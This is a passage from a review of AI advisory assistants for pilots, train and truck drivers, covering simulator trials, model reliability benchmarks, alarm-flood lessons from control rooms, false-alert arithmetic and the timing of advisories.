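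LISA's advantage also has several possible causes. It gave information without being asked, kept its messages short, read the aircraft's instruments and drew on a record of similar accidents. The chat assistant's instructions described only the aircraft and the two airports. If it had been able to read the tachometer and interrupt, it might also have caught the failing engine. The trial shows that LISA as a whole worked much better than a question-and-answer window, but not how much each feature contributed. The team also built LISA and chose the scenarios, so an independent replication would be useful.

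Some pilots relied too much on their assistant and others too little. Two followed a wrong answer. A new pilot using LISA deliberately ignored its advice, then blamed it for not preventing the accidents. Many in the chat group gave up on their assistant after a few exchanges, and many found it frustratingly wordy.

The pilots flew a desktop simulator without motion, after ten minutes of practice on it in a different aircraft. Most were private pilots, and few were from airlines. None of this explains the gap between the groups, but the crash rates should not be taken as estimates for real flying.

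### LeRAAT, the Learjet flights and JARVIS

Stanford University has built an assistant that is closer to LISA in one respect, because it receives data on the aircraft's state. Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a simulated Airbus A320neo. The assistant activates when the aircraft issues a master warning or caution, or when the pilot asks something. It then collects the flight data and warning messages, finds the ten most relevant passages in the manuals, adds information about weather and nearby runways, and sends everything to the model.

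Three professional pilots tried the assistant in two scenarios. In the first, an aircraft cruising between Miami and San Francisco developed a fuel imbalance. The assistant identified a possible leak and ranked the airports the pilot could divert to. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in poor weather, and the assistant advised the pilot to land because more systems might fail if the flight continued.

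All three pilots valued the help with choosing an airport and wanted to talk to the assistant instead of typing. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster than those who did not. However, the researchers give no times and don't treat this as a measure of success, and three pilots are too few to make it one. The trial also gives no information about commission errors, because the researchers do not report giving the pilots any wrong advice.

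They expect such assistants to be most useful in small private aircraft, whose pilots usually have less training than airline pilots. Those pilots may also be the least able to recognise when an assistant is wrong, as the flap answer at Telluride showed.

The Stanford group later tested its assistant in the air. Hickman reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, one with the assistant on an iPad and one without it. The Telluride trial had no such comparison with unassisted flight. The researchers measured workload, decision-making and how well the pilots diagnosed obscure failures, but Hickman gives no results because the team was still analysing them. Test pilots are unusually well trained to doubt an aircraft's systems, so a good result for them might not carry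 over to others.

JARVIS, a project funded by the European Union, has also compared assisted and unassisted flight. DLR (2025) announced that 21 commercial pilots had used the project's assistant, AIR-DA, in a cockpit simulator that autumn. In *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reports that each pilot went through three situations with and without AIR-DA: taxiing and take-off, cruise, and preparation for landing. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their decisions about the rest of the flight. CORDIS gives no results and says the data are still being evaluated. It calls AIR-DA an AI-driven assistant but does not say whether a language model writes its advice.

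### How reliable current models are

Models have improved a lot since Claude 3 Opus, so a crash that followed its advice in a 2025 trial is weak evidence about an assistant built today. Newer tests of models on their own give a better idea of how often such an assistant would be wrong.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in two small aircraft, such as restarting an engine in flight or dealing with an electrical fire. Each model attempted each task three times. It had to read the simulated instruments and operate the switches itself while an imaginary human pilot flew the aircraft. The researchers did not give the models the text of the emergency procedures, so the models had to rely on what they already knew. A run counted as a success only if the model completed the whole procedure without breaking a safety rule.

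The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs, and the worst in 12.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol broke a safety rule in only 2.7% of runs, and nearly all its other failures were safe but incomplete. Across all models, two-thirds of failed runs achieved the critical outcomes but left something else undone. An incomplete procedure may be less serious than a dangerous action, but an operator who believes the assistant has covered everything may not look for the missing step, which would be an omission error.

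The models were also inconsistent. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of the tasks. Models sometimes left out a step they had carried out in another run of the same task. An operator who gets a complete answer once can't assume the same question will get one again.

Yuan and colleagues examined the failed runs of four models and found that 39% contained a deliberate departure from the handbook. In one, DeepSeek's V4 Pro left the standby battery off while restoring electrical power because it treated this as part of the fire procedure. Several models gave the same kinds of reasons, which were plausible in general but wrong for the specific aircraft, as happened with the flaps at Telluride.

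More capable models still have this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of runs on 20 tasks from the scenarios where such reasons recurred, but in 80% of runs on 20 other tasks that were about equally hard for the weakest models. Such errors are difficult for an operator to catch because advice that fits most aircraft probably also matches what the operator expects.

A cab assistant would normally have the handbook, so it should be more accurate than the models were in this test. It would also advise an operator who could notice a missing step, while the models in the test acted alone. But the test gave the models clean instrument readings and no misheard speech. OpenAI has released more capable models since the test.

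Diagnosing a fault can be harder than carrying out a known procedure. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) reports a test with an underwater vehicle whose centre of gravity had shifted. With three different prompts, GPT-5.5 ranked the true cause first in 75%, 70% and 43% of trials, and among its top three in at least 85% with each prompt. Smaller models that run on local computers did worse, ranking it first in 0% to 30% of trials. This matters for trains and trucks that need an on-board model when they lose their data connection.

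Models also differ in how often they guess when they can't answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions in a test of factual knowledge. The firm's October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

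These percentages measure how often a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance when it doesn't know the answer, so they are not overall error rates. Suppose that two models each know the answers to 90 questions out of 100. On the other ten, a model that guesses 59% of the time gives about six wrong answers, while one that guesses 4% of the time gives fewer than one on average. The models would look equally knowledgeable, but the first would give a driver far more false advice. The difference is greatest when retrieval finds nothing and the model answers from memory, as IDAS-LLM does.

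### From wrong advice to wrong actions

The harm from wrong advice depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how often the operator goes along with it:

wrong actions = number of advisories × share that are wrong × share of those that the operator follows

Suppose an assistant gives 200 advisories in a year and 5% of them, or ten, are wrong. If operators follow 60% of those ten, they take six wrong actions. Both percentages are assumptions, because nobody has measured either one for a language model in a working cab. The 60% is slightly below the 65% in Skitka's experiment with students.

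| Case | Wrong advisories in 200 | Share followed | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Same assistant, operators in a hurry | 10 | 75% | 7.5 |
| Better assistant, operators check less | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

In the last row, the assistant makes a fifth as many mistakes, but wrong actions fall only to about a third of their earlier level because operators have become less watchful. Improving the model is still worthwhile here, but the benefit is smaller than the drop in its error rate suggests.

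The six wrong actions must also be compared with the mistakes operators would make unaided. If operators would mishandle 20 of the 200 situations, and correct advice prevents most of those mistakes, the assistant prevents more mistakes than it causes, as the aid did for Skitka's students. But if each of the 20 mistakes would have delayed a train by only a few minutes, and one of the six sends a train past the point where it could have stopped, comparing counts is wrong because it ignores how serious the mistakes are.

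## What control rooms show about false and excessive alerts

An assistant that sends unprompted advisories can send them when nothing is wrong, or send more than the operator can handle. Control rooms have dealt with both problems for decades, mostly from alarms far simpler than a language model.

### How one fault becomes a flood of alarms

A plant operator sits at a console that shows diagrams of the plant. Automatic controllers hold most temperatures, pressures and flows steady while the operator watches trends, which are graphs of the readings over time. An alarm sounds when a reading crosses a preset limit. The operator acknowledges it, works out the cause from the trends, finds the procedure, makes the change and waits to see whether the reading recovers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects every alarm to have a defined response and to leave enough time for it, according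 to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*

The parts of a plant are connected, so one fault can push many readings past their limits. If a cooling pump stops, the low-flow alarm comes first, followed by temperature and pressure alarms, then alarms from equipment downstream. A reading that hovers around its limit can trigger the same alarm repeatedly. All these alarms may be true, but only the first points to the pump. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) warns that plants without a clear alarm policy often give causes and effects similar priority, which makes the first alarm hard to pick out.

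An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. By the usual definition, it starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit. Staff shut down most of the other units but kept the catalytic cracking unit running.

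HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes an accident in which the control system showed a vessel's outlet valve as open when it was shut. Pumps kept feeding liquid hydrocarbon into the vessel until it was full, and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which was not designed for liquid. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon, which exploded about five hours after the trouble began. The last fires burned for two more days.

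HSE's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000) reports that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can diagnose a fault at that rate, and just acknowledging the alarms would have taken most of the operators' attention.

HSE concluded that the excessive alarms made the operators' response less effective, but it also listed poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, and displays that gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms might therefore not have prevented the explosion. The most misleading information in the control room came from a display that showed the shut valve as open, though the number of alarms gave the operators less chance to question it.

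### How many alarms are too many

The main international standard is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). British plants also use EEMUA 191, an industry guide. Its fourth edition came out in December 2024, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). The IChemE Safety Centre collected the usual alarm targets from the guide's third edition and a 2016 American standard, so a plant that adopts them should check them against the newer texts.

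| For each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Largest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |

At Milford Haven, the final rate was equivalent to 250 alarms in ten minutes, 25 times the target maximum. Alarm rates can also be excessive in everyday operation. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of investigators at Esso who counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, compared with the 72 that one alarm every ten minutes would have produced.

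The IChemE Safety Centre explains that the target is one alarm in ten minutes because an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading recover before taking on the next alarm. If alarms keep coming faster than that, the operator falls behind even when every alarm is true.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

An accurate detector can still be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose that a dangerous fault occurs in one of every 1,000 intervals of a minute. The detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of the intervals without one. Over 100,000 intervals, the expected results are:

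| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alert | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are true, or about 9%. In general, if p is the chance of a fault in an interval, d the chance of detecting it and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are true = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Few of the alerts are true because fault-free intervals are so common that false alarms in 1% of them outnumber all the faults. Catching every fault would raise the share of true alerts only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. For nine in ten alerts to be true, the detector could give a false alarm in only about one of every 9,000 fault-free intervals.

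In an eight-hour shift, this detector would give about five false alarms. A real fault would occur about once every 17 hours. If a cab had ten such detectors, each for a different fault, the driver would get about 48 false alarms per shift.

An alert that is right 9% of the time is still useful, because a fault is then 90 times as likely as it was before the alert. An operator should check it if the fault could be a fire. The same detector's silence is much more trustworthy, since only about one silent interval in 99,000 contains a fault.

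Designers often deliberately set a fire alarm's threshold low because missing a fire is worse than raising a false alarm. A lower threshold catches more fires but also produces more false alarms.

The calculation applies to an AI assistant that monitors a train's equipment and issues warnings unprompted. It matters less when a driver asks about a fault that has already stopped a converter, because a real fault is then already likely. A language model could also make a false alert more convincing. Given a faulty sensor reading, it might write a clear explanation, consistent with the manual, of a breakdown that never happened.

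### What false alarms and missed events do to operators

Operators learn from false alarms that an alert probably means nothing, so they respond slowly or not at all. If the system misses events, they learn that there may be a problem even when there is no alert, so they keep checking the instruments themselves and have less attention for other work. Researchers call responding to alerts "compliance" and trusting that no alert means no problem "reliance", a narrower meaning of reliance than in the rest of the literature on automation.

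*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two simulator experiments with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew an unmanned aircraft, searched for targets and watched for system failures, aided by an automated alert. They handled failures worse when the alert gave false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it missed failures. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent.

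A year later, the same two researchers and a colleague found that compliance (responding to alerts) and reliance (trusting the aid when it is silent) were less separate than in the earlier study. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid monitored a system. An aid prone to misses appeared to affect only how much students trusted its silence. An aid prone to false alarms made them respond less well to alerts and trust silence less, and it hurt overall performance more.

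The effects might overlap in this direction because a false alarm interrupts people and they soon find out it was false, whereas they may never notice a miss. Someone who has seen an aid raise ten false alarms may decide that the whole device is unreliable and start watching the gauges. The 2007 result is better evidence on the overlap because the researchers designed the experiment to test it, but both studies are small laboratory simulations.

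Evidence from real work is more reassuring. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that warned American controllers of aircraft getting too close to each other. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

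These controllers could see the traffic on their screens and judge an alert for themselves, so they needed it only as a backup. A train driver who gets a warning about an axle bearing can't see the bearing and has to judge the warning mostly by whether earlier ones were true. False alarms probably do more harm in that case, although neither the laboratory studies nor the air traffic data include a test of this.

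### An AI suggestion box in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Better advice might help operators through a flood of alarms by telling them which one matters. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 47 students who had limited knowledge of chemical engineering. The students ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. All of them had an alarm list and on-screen procedures, and about half also had an AI suggestion box.

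The box used two models, neither of them a language model. The first, built from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant, predicted the fault, identified its root cause and showed a shortened procedure, sometimes before any alarm sounded. The second, trained by trial and error, supplied the exact control setting, which the box showed only if it fell within the first model's range. An acknowledgement button blinked whenever the suggestion changed.

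The participants worked through three scenarios, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow-starting backup while reducing pump power.
- A temperature control failed in the heat recovery section and set off an alarm flood. Adjusting the cooling water did not solve the problem, so the supervisor sent a field operator to fix it while the participant kept the reactor from overheating.

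On average across the scenarios, the group with the box reacted and recovered faster, set the controls more accurately and had fewer alarms. They also reported a lower workload. But their situation awareness was lower, and the plant ended up in nearly the same condition in both groups. During the flood, participants with the box found it hard to recover the plant and to follow the recommended settings precisely. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures, which may explain why they were faster but less aware of the situation.

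The paper contradicts itself on two of these points. The abstract and conclusion report higher situation awareness with AI, but the results and discussion report lower. The results section is the better source here because it is closest to the questionnaires. The results section also reports that the group without AI performed better overall, while the discussion reports that the AI group did. The discussion is more plausible on this point because the researchers graded performance by recovery time, and the AI group recovered faster. The paper compares the groups' averages without significance tests, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

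Within the AI group, people who followed the suggested settings more closely recovered faster and had better awareness, but reported a higher workload. More capable participants may have found the suggestions easier to follow, so this does not show that following them made people better operators. Abbas and colleagues also treated the suggested settings as optimal, so we can't tell from the experiment what would happen if they were wrong.

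### Results for four kinds of support

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of support using the same plant and scenarios. The two papers come from one project and share a data repository, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first. The second study had 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and its analysis covers 87 of them, with 21 to 23 in each group.

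The researchers estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models. The Bayesian network represents how the measurements depend on one another, and the logistic regression combines them into one weighted score. Nearly everyone succeeded in the first scenario, so the table covers the other two.

| Support | Backup nitrogen, Bayesian network | Alarm flood, Bayesian network | Alarm flood, logistic regression |
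|---|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, alarms not prioritised | 69% | 22% | 31% |
| Paper procedures, prioritised alarms | 87% | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, prioritised alarms | 86% | 36% | 43% |
| The same with AI suggestions | 91% | 31% | 45% |

In the two simpler scenarios, the AI group had fewer alarms and reacted and recovered faster than the group with the same screens but no AI. In the flood, the only significant difference between these two groups was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. Their error rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.176).

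The Bayesian network ranks the AI group well below people with prioritised alarms and paper in the flood, while the logistic regression ranks the AI group first. The difference probably arises because the regression treats the group number, from 1 to 4, as a single quantity with a single weight. It therefore tends to show success rising steadily from one group to the next, with little room to show that Group 2 did best. The network can estimate each group separately, so its ranking is more believable.

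That still does not show that the AI made the flood worse, because Amazu and colleagues compared each group only with the next and never tested the AI group against the group with paper and prioritised alarms. If the 52% and 31% were the observed success rates, a rough test with groups this size would give a p-value of about 0.15. The best-supported finding for the flood is that prioritising the alarms reduced errors (p = 0.034), even though the number of alarms did not fall significantly. Participants seem to have benefited from knowing which alarms mattered.

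### Predicting which operators will fail

The 2025 study mainly aimed to predict errors from data that a plant already records, without eye trackers or other sensors on the operator. The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for always predicting success, since 28% of the test cases were errors.

The number of alarms was the best predictor in the network, followed by the scenario. Reaction time, meaning how soon the participant first switched the relevant control to manual, did not improve either model's predictions. This is a reason to be cautious about the AI group's faster reactions, since a quick first action did not make success more likely.

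A high alarm count is partly a result of failure. The researchers counted alarms over the whole scenario, and a participant who is failing lets more readings cross their limits. In the flood, they also defined an error as reaching the reactor's highest temperature alarm, so each error added an alarm to the count. The study does not show how early the model could have given a warning.

If the model were used as a live alert, most of its warnings would also be false when errors were rare. It caught 78% of the errors and wrongly predicted an error in about 6% of successful cases. When 28% of cases are errors, 84% of its warnings are right. If experienced operators made an error in only 1% of cases and the model kept the same accuracy, about 12% of its warnings would be right. A supervisor who received them would soon have the same reasons as the operators to ignore alerts.

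### What carries over to a cab

In a plant or a cab, even an accurate detector can give mostly false alerts when the events it detects are rare. One fault can also set off many messages in either place, as on the high-speed trains described earlier, whose screens fill with fault codes. Advice that arrives at the same time adds to what the driver has to read, unless it replaces some of those messages.

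The alarm-rate targets for control rooms do not transfer directly to cabs. The IChemE Safety Centre says that its benchmarks suit large plants with central control rooms and that other industries should adjust them. A train at 300 km/h travels 50 kilometres in the ten minutes that the benchmarks allow for each alarm. A false alert is also worse for a driver than for a plant operator, because the driver has to look away from the track to read it. At that speed, a driver who spent two seconds reading each of five false alerts in a shift would travel more than 800 metres in total without watching the track.

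Plant operators can usually get help from other people. In the simulated flood, the participant could call a supervisor, who sent someone to the equipment. A driver alone in a cab may have only a radio, and the mechanic may be busy, as in the neutral-section incident.

Plants also have automatic shutdown systems that act if the operator does not. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets out how far a plant may rely on the operator instead. An alarm and the operator's response count as a low-integrity measure if they reduce risk by no more than a factor of ten. Any claim of a greater reduction has to meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems. Train protection provides a similar backup for signals and speed, but not for equipment faults. Stopping is also a safe fallback for most plants and for many trains and trucks, but not for an aircraft in flight.

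HSE's principle that an alarm must leave enough time to respond is probably the most useful one for a cab. An advisory that leaves too little time only distracts the driver, which is an argument for withholding it.

### Alerts from cameras in truck cabs

Many trucks now have AI cameras that sound an alert when the driver seems to be using a phone, looking away or following too closely. These cameras would be a good source of evidence because they give unprompted alerts to drivers on the road every working day. However, nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of their false-alert rate.

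The best-known comparison comes from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which tested three camera brands in 2023. Motive's camera alerted drivers to 86% of unsafe behaviours, against 32% for Lytx and 21% for Samsara. Motive paid for the study. The percentages measure detection, so a camera could score well while raising many false alerts.

The US train-cab tests described earlier are the closest independent evidence, but they are a poor guide to trucks because the camera sounded no alerts and the eye-tracking glasses probably interfered with the camera. Even a camera that gave a false alert in only 1% of minutes would interrupt a driver six or seven times in 11 hours, the most a truck driver may normally drive in a shift under US rules.

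## When an advisory should appear

An advisory takes far longer to use than an alarm because the operator has to read or hear whole sentences before acting on it. Whether it helps depends on how much time the operator has and what else they must do in that time.

### The time budget

Advice can help only if

time available > time to generate it + notice it + read it + decide + act + a safety margin

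The time available starts with the event that creates the problem and ends at the last moment when the action would still work.

Suppose a driver travelling at 300 km/h gets a traction warning 5 km, or 60 seconds, before a neutral section. Assume the assistant takes 5 seconds to generate a 40-word answer, and the driver takes 2 seconds to notice it, 24 to read it while glancing back and forth to the track, 5 to decide and 5 to act. The total is 41 seconds, during which the train covers about 3.4 km, leaving 19 seconds before the neutral section.

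Those 19 seconds also have to cover the train's response. A train that accelerates at 0.3 metres per second squared gains only about 20 km/h in that time. A train at 300 km/h would probably coast through, and the train that stopped in a neutral section was presumably much slower. A slower train has more time before it reaches the section, but it also needs to gain more speed.

The table shows how quickly the margin shrinks. The slower generation time, 9.6 seconds, is the average for the railway emergency system described earlier. Reading time grows in proportion to the advisory's length.

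| Answer | Generate | Read | Total | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 5 s | 24 s | 41 s | 19 s |
| 40 words, slower generation | 9.6 s | 24 s | 45.6 s | 14.4 s |
| 60 words | 5 s | 36 s | 53 s | 7 s |
| 60 words, slower generation | 9.6 s | 36 s | 57.6 s | 2.4 s |
| 80 words | 5 s | 48 s | 65 s | none: 5 s too late |

Each extra word takes up 0.6 seconds of the driver's time, so about 32 more words use up the whole margin. *Thinking While Driving* (2025), a paper on route planning with language models, points out that a model also takes longer to write a longer answer, so the actual delay is greater.

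Some of the assumed times are also optimistic. A driver who spends ten seconds asking IDAS-LLM a question has lost half the margin. Two seconds may be too little for a busy driver to notice a message and turn to it. *Interrupted by my car*, a theoretical paper on automated cars, divides the response to a takeover request into ten stages and argues that an immediate correct response may be unrealistic. Ch, Mills and colleagues found in a simulator experiment with 19 people that drivers often switched between their other task and the driving before they took over.

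### Why the slowest answers matter

The time budget should not use a model's average delay, because a slow answer can leave the driver too little time. If nine answers out of ten take 3 seconds and the tenth takes 30, the average is 5.7 seconds, which fits comfortably within the budget. But the driver who gets the 30-second answer needs 66 seconds in total and has only 60.

Engineers look at high percentiles of response time, such as the 95th. In *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), a study of scheduling computing tasks for autonomous vehicles, 27 live calls to a language model took 3.0 seconds on average and 4.3 seconds at the 95th percentile. With so few calls, the 95th percentile depends on the one or two slowest, so it is weak evidence about rare long delays.

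The choice of percentile is a judgement about safety. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for in-car computers, uses the 99.9th percentile for safety-critical tasks but the 90th for its language model, which its developers do not class as safety-critical. If an assistant gives 200 advisories a year, meeting a deadline at the 90th percentile allows 20 late advisories a year, while meeting it at the 99.9th allows one every five years. The looser standard is reasonable for an assistant that finds restaurants, but not for one that advises on faults just before a deadline.

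The time limit should also cover the whole process, including input and output. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports road tests of DriveVA, an AI model that plans a vehicle's path. On a parked vehicle, the model's median calculation time met a deadline of 1.2 seconds, but the full delay, including receiving the camera image and sending out the plan, missed it at the 95th percentile. On the test loop, 20% of control steps were late, and the camera image used for the current plan was typically 2.26 seconds old. A cab assistant would similarly need time to collect fault codes, search the manuals and perhaps wait for a mobile connection.

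### The Agentic Driving Coach experiments

In *Agentic Driving Coach*, Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) tested language models under much shorter deadlines. Their coach received a simulated car's speed and position and gave one-sentence instructions to a simulated driver, who responded after half a second. It could also operate the brakes. The car had to stop at a sign 100 metres ahead, slow down for a new speed limit, or change lanes before a turn.

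Researchers compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model, with about 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They ran each model 300 times and set its deadline to the longest time it took.

| Model | Deadline | Distance covered in that time at 18 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 186 ms | 3 m |
| 8 billion | 250 ms | 4.5 m |
| 70 billion | 613 ms | 11 m |

The models still missed some deadlines, which is not surprising. If all runs are alike, the next one has a one in 301 chance of being slower than the previous 300. The coach called the model every tenth of a second, so it would miss a deadline about every 30 seconds. Prahlad and colleagues also blame the load from the rest of the program. They report that the model took longer when the car's speed and the driver's behaviour were changing, so late answers may be most common when the driver most needs them.

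The smallest model was the fastest, but the car failed to stop at the sign when following its instructions. With the largest model, the car stopped closer to the sign than with the middle one, and needed fewer instructions and less automatic braking. A correct answer 0.4 seconds later was more useful than a quicker, worse one. The case for the larger model is even stronger in the neutral-section example, where 0.4 seconds is 1% of the total time.

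The experiment is limited evidence about cabs for two reasons. The prompt gave the distances and speeds at which to warn or brake, so the smallest model failed at rules that a few lines of ordinary code could apply almost instantly. The response times come from a powerful workstation and answers of at most 30 tokens (roughly 20 words), and a computer on board a train could be much slower.

### What to do when the deadline passes

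The time budget also gives the latest moment at which an answer is worth displaying. In the neutral-section example, noticing, reading, deciding and acting take 36 seconds. If the designer reserves another 10 seconds as a margin, the assistant has 14 seconds to produce its answer. A later answer could only distract the driver, so the assistant should discard it. The assistant needs the train's position and speed to work out this limit, and an ordinary chat window does not have them.

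Displaying nothing is also a poor choice, because a driver who expects an answer may keep looking down for it. A short fixed message saying that no advice is available would end the wait. If there is time, the assistant could instead show a prewritten entry from a fault dictionary.

The fallbacks used in other systems would not always suit a cab. The scheduler in *When Do LLM Agents Help?* keeps its last settings or returns to a simple default, but a cab assistant that repeated its last advice might describe a situation that had passed. Prahlad's team suggests emergency braking or pulling over, which makes sense before a stop sign but not before a neutral section. *TriDrive* (2026), a prototype that warns drivers about risk, returns to the car's existing driver monitor when its inputs are out of date. This is the safest model for a cab, where the driver already has the usual displays and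 procedures.

An assistant could also start preparing advice earlier. In *Thinking While Driving*, simulated vehicles query the model about the next junction while they are still travelling towards it, so the model's delay does not hold them up. A train's route is known in advance, so an assistant could prepare advice on losing traction before each neutral section. It would have to discard that advice if the train's speed or condition changed.

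### The cost of an interruption

An operator who stops to read an advisory then has to resume the previous task. Monk, Boehm-Davis and Trafton (2004), in *Recovering From Interruptions*, studied this with people programming a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds, the recorder disappeared from the screen, and most participants had to follow a moving aeroplane with the mouse until the recorder returned. The researchers timed how long participants then took to make their next click.

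In the first experiment, with 20 students, people took 1.6 seconds to resume after following the aeroplane, compared with 1.1 seconds after looking at a blank screen. The researchers suggest that people's memory of what they were about to do fades unless they rehearse it, and that a demanding interruption prevents rehearsal. People also took longer to resume when they were stopped in the middle of a step, such as setting the start hour, than when they were stopped at an easier point. The difference was about 0.15 to 0.3 seconds for younger people and 0.2 to 0.475 seconds for older ones.

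People may resume a task at the wrong place after an interruption, which is a better reason to wait for a natural break than faster resumption. The 0.3 seconds saved is only 25 metres at 300 km/h, while the driver in the example spends two kilometres reading. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that about 2% of people's first clicks departed from their usual sequence after a three-second interruption, rising to about 10% after 38 seconds or more. They also cite US accident investigations that partly blamed crashes on interruptions to pilots' preflight checklists.

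The time needed to resume a task rose quickly with the length of the interruption, then levelled off after roughly 15 to 25 seconds. Reading a 40-word advisory in one go would cause a delay close to the longest observed. Glancing back and forth between the advisory and the track may help, because each look at the track reminds the driver what they were doing. But unlike a moving train, these laboratory tasks paused during the interruption.

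A warning just before the interruption may also help. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues proposed that people use the interval between an alert, such as a ringing phone, and the interruption to prepare for resuming their task. A chime three seconds before a spoken advisory would let a driver do this, but it would use three seconds of the time budget.

### Early and late warnings

Experiments on collision warnings show how much timing can matter. Lee, McGehee and colleagues tested 120 drivers in a moving simulator (*Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*, 2002). A voice asked the drivers to press a button and count how often the digit four appeared on a display near the mirror. Sometimes the car ahead began braking hard as soon as they pressed the button. Some drivers got an early warning, some a late one and some none.

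| | Early warning | Late warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from the car ahead braking to the warning | 0.15 s | 1.34 s | none |
| Average time from the car ahead braking to the driver releasing the accelerator | 1.35 s | 2.10 s | 2.21 s |
| Share of events that ended in a collision | 8.8% | 22.5% | 45.5% |

Giving the warning 1.2 seconds earlier cut collisions by more than half. Even the late warning halved collisions compared with no warning, which is harder to explain because it did not make the average driver react significantly faster. Perhaps it mainly helped the drivers who were slowest to react, who were the most likely to crash.

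In *Effect of Warning Timing on Collision Avoidance Behavior*, McGehee, Brown and colleagues found a similar advantage when the car ahead was stationary. Their early and late settings were based on assumed driver reaction times that differed by only half a second.

These results favour early messages, but an earlier threshold also triggers more messages about situations that would have resolved themselves. Some of Lee's drivers did not comply with the warnings, and the researchers expected nuisance alarms in real cars to make non-compliance more common. The warning was only a sound and an icon, and the right response was always to brake. No driver could read a sentence of advice in the 1.2 seconds between the early and late warnings. When a hazard develops that quickly, the operator needs a warning or automatic braking, and an advisory can only interfere.

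### Holding messages back

The assistant can delay messages that are not urgent. Monk and colleagues recommended in 2004 that in-car systems hold noncritical messages until the driver finishes a manoeuvre such as a lane change. They mention early research on "workload managers", systems that time messages this way, but did not test one in their own experiments. Their advice is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from people programming a video recorder.

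The time budget limits how long a message can wait. In the neutral-section example, the assistant could hold the 40-word answer for nine seconds while the driver passed a signal, and ten seconds of margin would remain. Holding it for 20 seconds would make it useless. A message about a fault that matters only at the next station could wait for several minutes.

To limit distraction, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, introduced what pilots call the sterile-cockpit rule in *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981). During critical phases of flight, the rule forbids airline and air-taxi crews to do anything unnecessary for safe operation, such as ordering galley supplies or chatting. Critical phases are taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. The FAA first proposed to cover all flight except cruise, but narrowed the rule partly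 because short flights have little cruise and partly because a commenter argued that conversation can keep crews alert.

The agency had reviewed 475 reports in which distraction appeared to explain an error. Of these, 209 fell under altitude alerts and 91 under equipment malfunctions. The published table does not make clear whether the equipment distracted the crews or they were distracted while using it. Either way, a rule against unnecessary activity does not stop necessary equipment from distracting a crew.

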